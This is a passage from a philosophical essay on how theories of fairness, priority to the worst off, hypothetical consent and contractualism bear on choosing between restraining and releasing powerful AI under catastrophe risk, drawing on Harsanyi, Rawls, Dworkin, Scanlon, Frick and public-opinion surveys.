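A gamble can look good for everyone only because nobody knows who will lose. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people, Carlie and Dave, a lifetime total of 80 and the other 20, while a safer policy would give each of them 49. Each expects 50 from the toss, so each has a reason to prefer it. But if a prioritarian scores outcomes by adding the square roots of the two totals, the toss scores 13.4 and the safer policy scores 14. If she chooses the toss, she knows that the result will be worse by her own standard whichever way the coin lands.

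The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this kind of case to show that no prioritarian rule can always recommend what gives everyone better prospects and also always recommend what leads to a better outcome however things turn out. This assumes that people's interests follow their expected well-being.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that concern for whoever will end up worst off should take priority over improving each person's prospects. In their main example, Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both boys a medicine that leaves each with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. Or she can give both a medicine that will fully preserve one boy's sight and leave the other's severely impaired, at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to be the one who keeps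 full sight. The second medicine gives each boy an expected 0.825, so a guardian who thought only of his own boy's interests would choose it.

If Teresa knew which boy would lose from the gamble, she would choose the equal medicine, whether the loser was Adam or Bill, because she thinks it more important to help the worse-off boy than to give the other perfect sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. If you know you would make the same choice whatever the full information turned out to be, you should make that choice without waiting for it. The guardians' agreement matters little, since one of them would withdraw it if he knew the facts.

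Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to a 2009 decision by an American task force, which recommended against routine breast-cancer screening for women in their forties because it judged that the expected burdens on each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. They accept that a doctor acting for one patient should decide based on that patient's prospects, but they think public officials also have to consider how unequal the results will be.

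This reasoning can still allow for Diamond's point. One can describe Bob's outcome as "got nothing, but had a fair chance", and count it as less unfair than getting nothing with no chance. Teresa would then weigh that fairness against the loser's worse sight, but she can't treat the chance as if it had improved his sight.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that the argument has no force where everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, because full information would then sometimes favour one choice and sometimes the other. The two-group example is such a case, because the government would release the AI if it knew the AI would succeed, but not if it knew a catastrophe was coming. So the argument can't show that the government should reject ex ante priority when the danger is a shared catastrophe.

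Priority to the worst off does apply to how an AI's benefits are divided. Suppose a developer can build a health system that will moderately help two poor districts, or a bolder one that will transform the district it suits better and do nothing for the other. Nobody can tell in advance which district that is, and the bolder system gives both slightly better prospects. The developer still knows that the bolder system would leave one district with nothing, and may know that whichever district lost, the developer would regret the division.

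### A rule between the two

Fleurbaey proposes a rule that respects people's prospects when a risk creates no inequality, but still counts inequality when it arises. For each possible outcome, one finds the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome, and then averages those levels over all the outcomes.

With square roots, restraint is as good as everyone having 41.2, a success is as good as everyone having 74.9, and a catastrophe is as good as everyone having 18.7. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is then 60%, close to the 61% under ex ante priority. If AI barely reaches the poor, the limit is 25%. If the whole population is poor, it is 83%, so the rule allows people to take a risk that they all share and that is in their interest.

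Another of his rules weights people by rank, so that the worse-off group counts more because others are above it. If each poor person counts twice as much as each well-off person, the limit in the original example is 65%. Applying the weights to prospects or to outcomes gives the same limit, because the poor rank below the well-off in their prospects and in every outcome. So the nine-point gap between ex ante and ex post priority arises because the square root changes a person's weight as her own level rises and falls, not because chances and results conflict in general.

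Unlike ex ante and ex post priority, both of Fleurbaey's rules can make the right choice depend on people whom it can't affect, including the dead. Suppose ten people have lived and died for each person now alive, and each of the dead had a lifetime total of 5. Including them in the averaging rule lowers the limit from 60% to 53%. It is hard to see why the misery of people long dead should make it wrong to run a 57% risk today.

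Fleurbaey replies that comparisons with the past are not always absurd, since many people would find it ominous if a gamble might leave future generations worse off than their ancestors. He also suggests leaving past generations out, but admits that the evaluation would then depend on when one makes it. Neither answer fully removes the difficulty.

### Equal risk and mass death

Even if one counts only the number of deaths, a wish to spread risk evenly also conflicts with a wish to avoid disasters that kill many people at once, as Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. Exactly one person will die, but the risk is as unequal as it could be. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the burden is equal and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both will die.

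Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict can disappear when risks are dependent. If a coin decides which of the two people dies, each faces a 50% risk and there is no chance of a double death. If the coin decides whether both live or both die, each still faces a 50% risk, but the chance of a double death is 50%.

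An AI catastrophe would expose everyone to the same risk of death and concentrate all the deaths in a single event. Restraint leaves people exposed to diseases that kill a fairly predictable number every year and put some people at much greater risk than others. Release is therefore better for equalising risk but worse for avoiding mass death.

*Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) separates the two concerns with an example about contaminated food. Three people each have a value of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. In the first case, there is a one-in-three chance that all three die. In the second, one particular person is certain to die. Both cases have one expected death. If square roots are used to express a dislike of inequality among people, the shared risk scores 2/3 and the certain death 4/9. If they are used to express a dislike of variation between possible outcomes, the scores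 are reversed. Ex post priority in the two-group example combines both effects, which is why it can favour caution even when a risk creates no inequality.

Bovens suggests that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the worst result is death, and avoiding inequality may matter more when it is financial ruin. An early survey in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks to everybody that add up to one expected death. Most answers showed an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risk. This is some evidence of what the public would accept, though people may dislike mass death for reasons that such a simple choice doesn't reveal.

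Fleurbaey thinks this aversion rests on an illusion. In his view, people recoil from a shared disaster because it threatens the generations that would follow, and there is no reason to count the disaster twice in a calculation that already includes those generations. For a given number of expected deaths, a hazard that kills everyone or no one also has the smallest chance of killing anybody. This is a good argument about floods or contaminated food, but his framework assumes that the same people will exist whatever happens, and human extinction would prevent later generations from existing.

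The two-group example leaves those generations out too. Suppose one more group of the same size would be born later, with lifetime totals of 70 under restraint, 80 after a success, and zero if they never exist. The highest acceptable risk on the simple sum then falls from 55% to 37%. With ten such groups it falls to 18%, below the limit the well-off would choose for themselves. On a person-affecting view, the limit would stay at 55%.

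## What people would agree to if they did not know their place

A defender of restraint can argue that everyone, including the poor, would have agreed to it before knowing who would lose by it, and that a rule wrongs nobody who would have accepted it. She then doesn't have to show that restraint is best for the poor. On this view, it is enough that the residents of the fever region would have agreed to the board's four-week review, even though they never did.

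The defence has two premises: that people would agree to restraint under fair conditions, and that a hypothetical agreement can justify a real burden. Philosophers usually model fair conditions with a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a fever patient or an engineer in a rich city can't tailor the rules to favour herself. Her choice would depend on what else she knows.

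### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi proposed one version of this choice in the 1950s. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone who must choose between two social systems and would have an equal chance of landing in any position in the chosen one. He argues that a rational person would pick the system with the higher expected well-being, which is the one with the higher average well-being because every position is equally likely.

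This chooser would accept the board's review. If she could be any of the world's eight billion people, her chance of being one of the 600 who die during it is about 1 in 13 million. The review also cuts her risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million, which is 13 times as large. Once she learns that she lives in the fever region, the review adds 200 times as much risk for her as it removes. According to the defence of restraint, the choice she made before she knew this is the one that counts.

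She can make it only if she knows the invented one-in-a-million figure, the number of outbreaks, and how much each person loses. The number of outbreaks matters because by the fourteenth the review leads to more deaths than it prevents. If the fever mainly killed children who would have lived another 60 years, while the average person has 40 years left, then by the ninth outbreak the review would lead to more years of life lost than saved.

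Harsanyi adds that the chooser must judge each position by the preferences of the person in it. To decide whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, he says, one has to ask whether the students like fish. So if people on low incomes would accept more danger for a large rise in living standards, as Jones's model suggests, the chooser has to take that into account, even if she would feel differently in a comfortable job. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons between people often go wrong, but says we make them whenever we decide which friend needs our help most.

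She would not accept every form of restraint either. Cutting the review from four weeks to one would save 450 lives, so she would agree to the three extra weeks only if they accounted for at least 450 of the 8,000 lives the review is expected to save, or about 6%. She would not agree to them if the board finds nearly all the faults it will ever find in the first week.

### Securing the worst position

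John Rawls developed the best-known version of the veil in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the imagined situation the original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a general agreement among free and equal people on the basic terms of cooperation for their society. Rawls's choosers don't know their chance of ending up in any given position, so each tries to make the worst position as good as possible. They adopt equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and they allow further inequalities only if these most benefit the least advantaged.

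Rawls's choosers need to know who is worst off under each policy, but not how many people will be fever patients. If they look for the single worst-off individual, the review may make no difference, because some children die of fever during the doctors' six-week trial whether or not a board meets afterwards. Rawls, however, compares the life prospects of whole groups. If the people of the fever region are the least advantaged group, the review makes their prospects worse, and Rawls's choosers would reject it, though Harsanyi's chooser accepts it. They might accept it if the region got something in return, such as better health care.

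That result assumes the choosers can use the one-in-a-million figure. Rawls objected to relying on probabilities that have no basis in evidence, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to doctors' long records of fevers. If the choosers set the figure aside and guarded against the worst that could happen, they might insist on restraint however unlikely the catastrophe was. So Rawls's veil can support either policy, depending on whether the choosers treat the danger from AI as a risk they can estimate.

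Harsanyi thinks it irrational to guard against the worst outcome regardless of its probability. He imagines a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much she wants the other job. He also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses, your choice shows which result you think is at least as likely as the other. Likewise, someone who always guards against the worst acts as if it were almost certain.

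This is a good reason not to ignore probability, but Harsanyi's choosers would still have to decide which probability to use. If one put the risk of catastrophe from an unrestrained AI at one in a million and another put it at one in ten, they would disagree about restraint behind the veil just as people do now.

Rawls never meant maximin, which gives priority to the worst off, to settle every decision. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient, who would gain only a few months. Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, which shape people's prospects from birth and are hard to opt out of. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense".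 He argued that a country also has to decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

Rawls can reply that the kind of decision matters, not the number of people, since the rules of a game have to meet standards that a single move does not. But a national health service is arguably one of society's basic institutions, so Harsanyi's larger example is still a problem for Rawls.

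The same limit affects what Rawls's veil can show about AI. A company's choice to make one medical system wait for approval looks like a single move, while a national law on licensing AI looks more like one of the rules. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether private companies can belong to the basic structure. Some philosophers include only institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others include any institution with profound enough effects. On the broader view, a company's code of conduct might qualify if a country's clinics, schools and employers all came to depend on that company's models.

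Rawls also meant his theory for the members of one society, and he later declined to extend the principle about the least advantaged to the whole world. Most of the people whom the review protects live in different countries from the fever patients. Anyone who uses Rawls to defend or attack a worldwide system of restraint therefore goes beyond what he claimed.

### Future people behind the veil

The chooser might also turn out to be someone not yet born. If the two-group example also includes ten later groups, each with lifetime totals of 70 under restraint and 80 after a success, the highest acceptable risk on the simple sum falls from 55% to 18%. Harsanyi's chooser reaches the same 18% limit only if she counts never being born as zero.

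| Who the chooser might be | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Anyone alive now | 55% |
| Anyone who ever lives | 23% |
| Anyone who might live, counting never being born as zero | 18% |

If she is certain to exist, she compares an average of 20 for the two present groups, the only ones who live if there is a catastrophe, with an average of about 66 for all twelve groups under restraint. A rule that maximises the average attaches no value to the number of people who live, so her limit falls only because later people would be better off than we are. If they were only as well off as the present average under each policy, 45 with restraint and 75 after a success, including them would leave the limit at 55%.

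If the chooser counts the chance of never being born, the number of people who will exist matters to her choice, but it is hard to say what she is then imagining. Although she can picture life as a fever patient, she can't picture never existing or say why she should give that outcome a value of zero.

Once the number of lives at stake matters, it can outweigh everything else. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) uses Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today are counted. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but now thinks it is unnecessary, because an AI that might kill everyone alive today is bad enough.

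Restraint with AI resembles saving, because people now give something up for people later. Harsanyi points out that giving priority to the worst off would require no saving at all, since technology will probably make later generations richer anyway. By the same reasoning, the fever patients would owe nothing to better-off descendants. Rawls avoids this conclusion by assuming that the people choosing principles without knowing their place care about their descendants. Harsanyi objects that this assumption is ad hoc, since the choosers are otherwise self-interested. If they do care, they presumably want those descendants to exist, which makes restraint far more attractive to them.

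Utilitarians have the opposite problem. In 1928 Frank Ramsey calculated that maximising well-being over all generations could require a country to save much more than half its income. Harsanyi thinks this is too much to require, partly because investments often lose their value, as canals did when the railways came. Sacrifices made for safety can lose their value in the same way. If researchers find a cheap method of controlling AI in 2035, some of the deaths that slower precautions caused before then will have done very little to make people safer.

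### Whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone

Nobody actually agreed to restraint, even if everyone would have. Dworkin argues in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would surely have accepted a rule requiring this if someone had suggested it before the game. In Dworkin's view, this shows only that the rule is fair and sensible, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that.

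In another of his examples, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

The woman who will die in 2038, two years before a delayed cure arrives, is in a similar position. Behind the veil she might have accepted the delay, because she was unlikely to be one of the people it would kill, but now she knows she is. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what she knows when she chooses, from her actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in your antecedent interest to sell a betting ticket on a long shot for twice what you paid. That doesn't mean someone may take it from you at that price when the horse is about to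 win.

So consent before birth can't bind her the way a promise could. If she had really voted for the delay while healthy, her vote would at least be something to hold her to, though many people would hesitate to hold a dying woman to it.

Rawls thought the conditions of his contract express judgements about fairness that we already accept, including the judgement that people should not design rules to suit themselves. He did not claim that the contract binds anyone as a promise does. The veil is therefore a test of whether a rule is fair, and the argument depends on whether a fair person would ignore the woman's illness. There is a case for ignoring it, because a policy that affects billions can't depend on the objection of whoever loses by it, and the people whom a catastrophe would kill could object too. But she would lose thirty years of life, while the poker player would lose only a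 lucky pot. Behind the veil, her loss becomes one small probability among billions, whereas contractualists would compare her objection directly with those of other people.

Dworkin accepts some arguments from imaginary choices. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, observes that both philosophers use such choices in their theories of justice, and Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought against misfortunes such as disability. People who accepted restraint without knowing their place would probably have wanted some insurance against losing by it. If so, the fever patients' families, who got nothing, did not receive the arrangement that everyone would supposedly have agreed to.

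Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. He imagines two unconscious patients who both need a blood transfusion to survive. One would accept it, but the other is a devout Christian Scientist who would refuse. Both would benefit equally from living, yet the doctor has a reason to hesitate over treating the second patient that doesn't apply to the first. Enoch concludes that what people would agree to can matter.

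Critics answer that the reasons behind the imagined consent, such as the first patient's wish to go on living, justify the treatment, rather than the consent itself. Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know those reasons. The patient might fear death, feel a duty to her family or want to finish a philosophy paper, and in each case the doctor may treat her because she would agree.

According to Enoch, we ask for consent for two reasons. One is that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. This explains why a doctor may treat an unconscious patient who would have refused only because he was afraid of needles, since the patient doesn't identify with that fear. A Christian Scientist who refuses treatment is different because her faith is central to who she is. The other reason is sovereignty, or having the last say. If Enoch asks his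 daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she overrules him about his own dinner, even though none of his deepest commitments are threatened.

Hypothetical consent can satisfy the first concern, but not the second. If a decision is mine, what I would have decided in other circumstances makes no difference. A dictatorship that perfectly matched its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters so much in politics that attempts to base a government's authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

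His defence does little to support the argument from the veil, because it relies on what a particular person cares about most, which the veil conceals. Applying it to the woman of 2038 would require knowing her priorities. A delay that protects her grandchildren fits the life she has chosen if their survival matters most to her, but not if she cares most about finishing her life's work. This kind of consent could help to justify restraint to some patients, but others would have just as strong a complaint as before.

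Sovereignty gives her a different but limited claim. She can reasonably demand the last say on whether she takes an untested drug, but not on whether eight billion other people should face a danger for her sake. A company that wants to release the AI can't claim that say on those people's behalf either.

### Choosing a rule for an AI

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies at DeepMind to test what people choose for an AI when they don't know their place. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain and kept the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each person joined a group of four whose members earned money by harvesting trees. Some fields had many trees and others few, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in four of the five studies believed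 they were people.

Each participant chose a rule for the assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged members or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others found out only afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged. In the second study, with 890 recruits, their odds of making that choice were 2.6 times those of people who knew. The effect also appeared in a version where participants moved a figure around a screen and watched the assistant work. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results.

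The researchers then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now earn more under the other rule. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their place kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and no longer benefited from it, only 29% and 33% of the two groups chose it again.

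These results support Rawls's prediction of what people would choose more than his explanation of why. In his account, people act out of self-interest, protecting themselves in case they end up in the worst position. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in choices made behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for about 51%. One participant wrote, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone". But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and people often explain their choices with nobler reasons than their real ones.

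The studies support giving priority to the disadvantaged when an AI that is already running distributes help. They do not show what people would choose if an AI might kill everyone. Participants could lose at most a bonus of £1.50, and the assistant could only add trees. They could not choose to hold it back, and they did not have to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely gain. A participant who wanted the assistant in the poorest field might still favour either restraint or release for a medical AI.

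Participants chose between only two rules, which also limits the results. Weidinger and colleagues note that people in some earlier experiments preferred a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. Such people might accept restraint only if the sick were sure of decent care in the meantime. The researchers also want comparisons between cultures, which matter here because none of the participants lived in a poor country.

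### Asking people instead

If hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent, an obvious alternative is to ask people. Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver whose route is blocked by an opening bridge. The driver at least asks his passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström asks for collective democratic consent, given in elections where the danger from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. At present, he says, "we have none of this". He doesn't ask for the consent of each person on Earth, as a doctor must get from each patient before an operation, because one refusal could then stop any project that affects many people, and technological progress would halt. He cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than individual consent shouldn't be called informed consent, because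 it leaves people unable to opt out.

In his later reply to Bostrom's paper on timing, Häggström asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". The charge has some force, since calculating what would be good for people doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it on them. But who may decide is a separate question from when a launch would serve people's interests, which is what Bostrom was asking and what a voter would want to know.

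A vote would also have to cover more than one release. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

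Restraining AI would need voters' agreement as much as lifting the restraints would. More than four in five people live outside high-income countries, so people in poorer countries would cast most of the votes in a world vote on either policy. Surveys suggest that they are more hopeful about AI than people in high-income countries.

People in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced ones and are more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. The differences remain after allowing for age and education, and they are especially consistent in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. People in emerging economies are also more likely to think existing regulation and safeguards are adequate, so they may see less need for further restraint.

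More recent surveys show a similar pattern. In a Gallup poll of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026), but *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Western countries in the poll showed high levels of worry. The charity Restless Development and two universities surveyed 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning, according to Stuff, and allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026) describes the respondents as generally more optimistic than their Western peers about work and social life.

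In 32 countries, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. A Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 richer and poorer countries, just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026).

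The balance between hope and fear also depends on the question, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still dislike encountering AI everywhere. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in every country except Israel and South Korea were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to the Economics Observatory. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

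Given these surveys, it is risky for people in rich countries to assume that the world's poor share their caution. But a student in Kampala who expects AI to help with her studies has not agreed to a 1% chance of extinction, and she may be thinking of tools that limits on the most powerful systems would not affect. We also can't learn much from the results for "emerging" and middle-income countries about the very poorest people, many of whom have never used the internet.

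A vote that put the right question to everyone affected could still fail the people with the strongest complaint. If one voter in a hundred is gravely ill and the healthy favour restraint by 60 to 40, restraint wins even if every patient votes against it.

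## Weighing one person's complaint against another's

A patient who is outvoted may still have the strongest objection of anyone affected by restraint. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, take such objections seriously however few people share them. In the best-known version of the view, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people know who they are, unlike behind the veil of ignorance. The woman who will die in 2038 can therefore object to a delayed cure because of what the delay does to her.

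### Why the numbers may not count

Scanlon lets people complain about a principle only on the basis of how it affects them, so nobody can complain on behalf of the total number of lives. People also cannot combine their complaints into a bigger one. One has to compare complaints in pairs and choose the principle against which the strongest complaint is weakest.

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good, explains this with Scanlon's own example. A technician has touched exposed wires in the room that transmits the World Cup final, and he is getting very painful shocks. You can free him only by cutting the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks you must, even if the annoyance of millions of viewers adds up to more than the technician's pain, because no single viewer loses anything close to what he does.

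Numbers do matter when complaints are equally strong. Scanlon argues that if you can save either one person or two others from death, you should save the two. Otherwise the second of the two could complain that you had acted as if she were not there.

The people whom restraint protects can seem to be in the same position as the football viewers. The board's review in the fever region saves thousands of lives in expectation, but it cuts each person's risk by only one in a million. A patient already ill with the fever, meanwhile, may lose her only chance of living. If we compare her complaint with any one of theirs, hers is by far the stronger.

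### A cure for one patient against safety for everyone

The comparison is closer when the danger is larger. Suppose a delay lowers everyone's risk of death by two percentage points but also lowers one patient's chance of a cure by ten. Ex ante contractualists measure each person's complaint by how much a decision worsens that person's prospects. The patient shares in the extra safety, so the delay lowers her chance of survival by eight points. Releasing the AI would lower everyone else's chance by two. Her complaint is the strongest, so ex ante contractualists would favour release.

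If she loses only a 0.1-point chance from the delay, she gains 1.9 points overall and has no complaint. Everyone then has a complaint against release, so the test favours delay.

Chances of survival are a rough measure, because people have different amounts of life to lose. If the patient has two years left and a cure would add 30, a ten-point chance of it is worth three years to her, and the extra safety is worth only about two weeks. A child with 70 years ahead loses 1.4 years on average from a two-point risk. The patient's complaint is still stronger than the child's, unless her lost chance is below about five points.

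But release would be an astonishing choice, because a two-percentage-point risk of death for eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, while the delay would cause an expected 0.1 deaths.

Many philosophers who sympathise with contractualism avoid this result by letting lesser complaints add up when they are serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. Ten people facing quadriplegia might then outweigh one facing death, though no number of football fans could outweigh the technician. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) draws a test of relevance from Alex Voorhoeve's work. A person's complaint is relevant only if she could permissibly refuse to bear that harm to spare someone else the greater one. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he would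 be wrong not to cross, so a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a likely death.

Surely nobody has a duty to accept a one-in-fifty risk of dying to raise a stranger's chance of a cure by ten points. So when the risk is two points, the complaints against release pass Curran's test, and if they can be added together, billions of them easily outweigh the patient's. A one-in-a-million risk is more like Harry's. In the fever region, limited aggregation supports the patients as strongly as Scanlon's stricter rule does.

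### Judging by who dies

Ex post contractualists consider who would suffer in each possible outcome, even if nobody can say in advance who that will be. Billions of people die if release ends in catastrophe, while the patient dies of a disease the AI would have cured if the delay turns out badly. Every victim has a complaint against dying, and since far more people die in the catastrophe, the test favours delay.

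But this reasoning would favour delay even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Curran points out that it would also rule out a new flight path on which a plane might one day crash and kill an islander, since no passenger's convenience compares with a death. Following Michael Otsuka, she weights an ex post complaint by how much the decision changes the probability of the harm. An AI catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so each victim's complaint is worth 2% of a death, however many victims there are. The patient's complaint is worth about 10%, so the test again favours release.

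With many patients, the discounted ex post test can disagree with the ex ante one. If 10,000 patients each independently lose 0.1 percentage points from their chance of survival, about ten will die who would have lived, and at least one almost certainly will. That person's complaint against the delay is nearly undiscounted. The table shows which policy each test favours if complaints are never added together.

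| Test | One patient loses 10 points | One patient loses 0.1 points | 10,000 patients each lose 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Release | Delay | Delay |
| Ex post, ignoring probability | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Ex post, discounting for probability | Release | Delay | Release |

The bottom-right result depends on the patients' chances being independent. If 0.1% is instead the probability that the AI finds any cure in time, either all 10,000 patients will live or all will die. Each patient's complaint then shrinks to 0.1% of a death, and the test favours delay.

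James (2012) explains in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that both approaches have a drawback. Contractualists who allow objections based on actual outcomes struggle to justify the risks that most public policy creates. If contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Frick's case for judging prospects

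Johann Frick defends the ex ante test in his 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk*. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) retells Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and an independent 0.1% chance of death. Ex post contractualists would choose the first, because some children would almost certainly die if given the second, and a death is worse than a paralysed leg.

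Frick asks what we would choose for one child. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine gives her an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we chose the vaccine that gave their child the best prospects.

A third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but certainly fail for 1,000 others because of their genes. We know which children they are. About as many would die as with the second vaccine, but Frick rejects the third because we could not tell those thousand families the same thing. A delay in AI resembles the third vaccine for a patient who is already dying, but it may be more like the second for healthy people who might fall ill later and who also gain some safety.

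When people's interests conflict, Frick favours whoever has the most at stake. In another of his cases, a miner is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners. Prevention would save two lives in expectation, but each of the hundred could complain only of missing a two-point reduction in risk, so Frick would rescue the trapped man. He admits that with enough other miners, perhaps a thousand, his view "goes too far". He would then let concern for people's overall well-being decide. 160 million expected deaths surely exceed whatever threshold he has in mind, so he would presumably accept the delay that deprives the patient of a ten-point chance.

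Rüger doubts that contractualists can appeal to such reasoning whenever their own theory gives an unwelcome answer. He thinks a theory that allows this loses most of its value.

### Victims whom nobody can name

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante test gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim is. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages, each in a glass box, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the 25, which will disfigure those inside, or at the one, which will kill its occupant. If you can see that Zeta is in the box of ordinary glass, contractualists agree that you should protect her.

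If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. On a ten-point scale, each can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under the ex ante test, he may now kill whoever is in the weak box, although the only change is that you can't see who it is. By the same logic, a regulator could strengthen the case for a delay by not finding out which patients the delay will kill.

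The ex ante test can also give conflicting results when a policy unfolds in stages. Suppose the fever region's residents, while still healthy, consider a package that combines the board's review with better clinics. The review adds 1 in 5,000 to each resident's risk of death, and the clinics take away 1 in 4,000, so everyone gains. Then the fever arrives, and a woman who has caught it faces a one-in-ten chance of dying because of the review. The package passes the test beforehand, but the review fails it once she is ill.

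Defenders of the test can insist that each step be justifiable to everyone at the time, but that might rule out a package that improves everyone's prospects. If they instead consider only the first stage, they may have to accept far worse policies. For example, a rule that let doctors seize a few people at random each year for fatal experiments could also improve everyone's prospects if the experiments saved enough lives.

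*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another difficulty, arguing that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of a risky but useful practice should get reasonable compensation. If a risk was justifiable to the fever patients when the board took it, it is hard to see why their families should receive anything after the harm has happened.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, thinks the choice between prospects and outcomes is badly framed. He asks instead whose complaints should count. In a series of cases, most of them Otsuka's, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it in a way that costs Bob Johnson of Florida a leg, or in a way that endangers 40 million Californians. The danger to California takes four forms:

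- **Dust:** one Californian will certainly die because of a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who has it.
- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel will pick one Californian to die.
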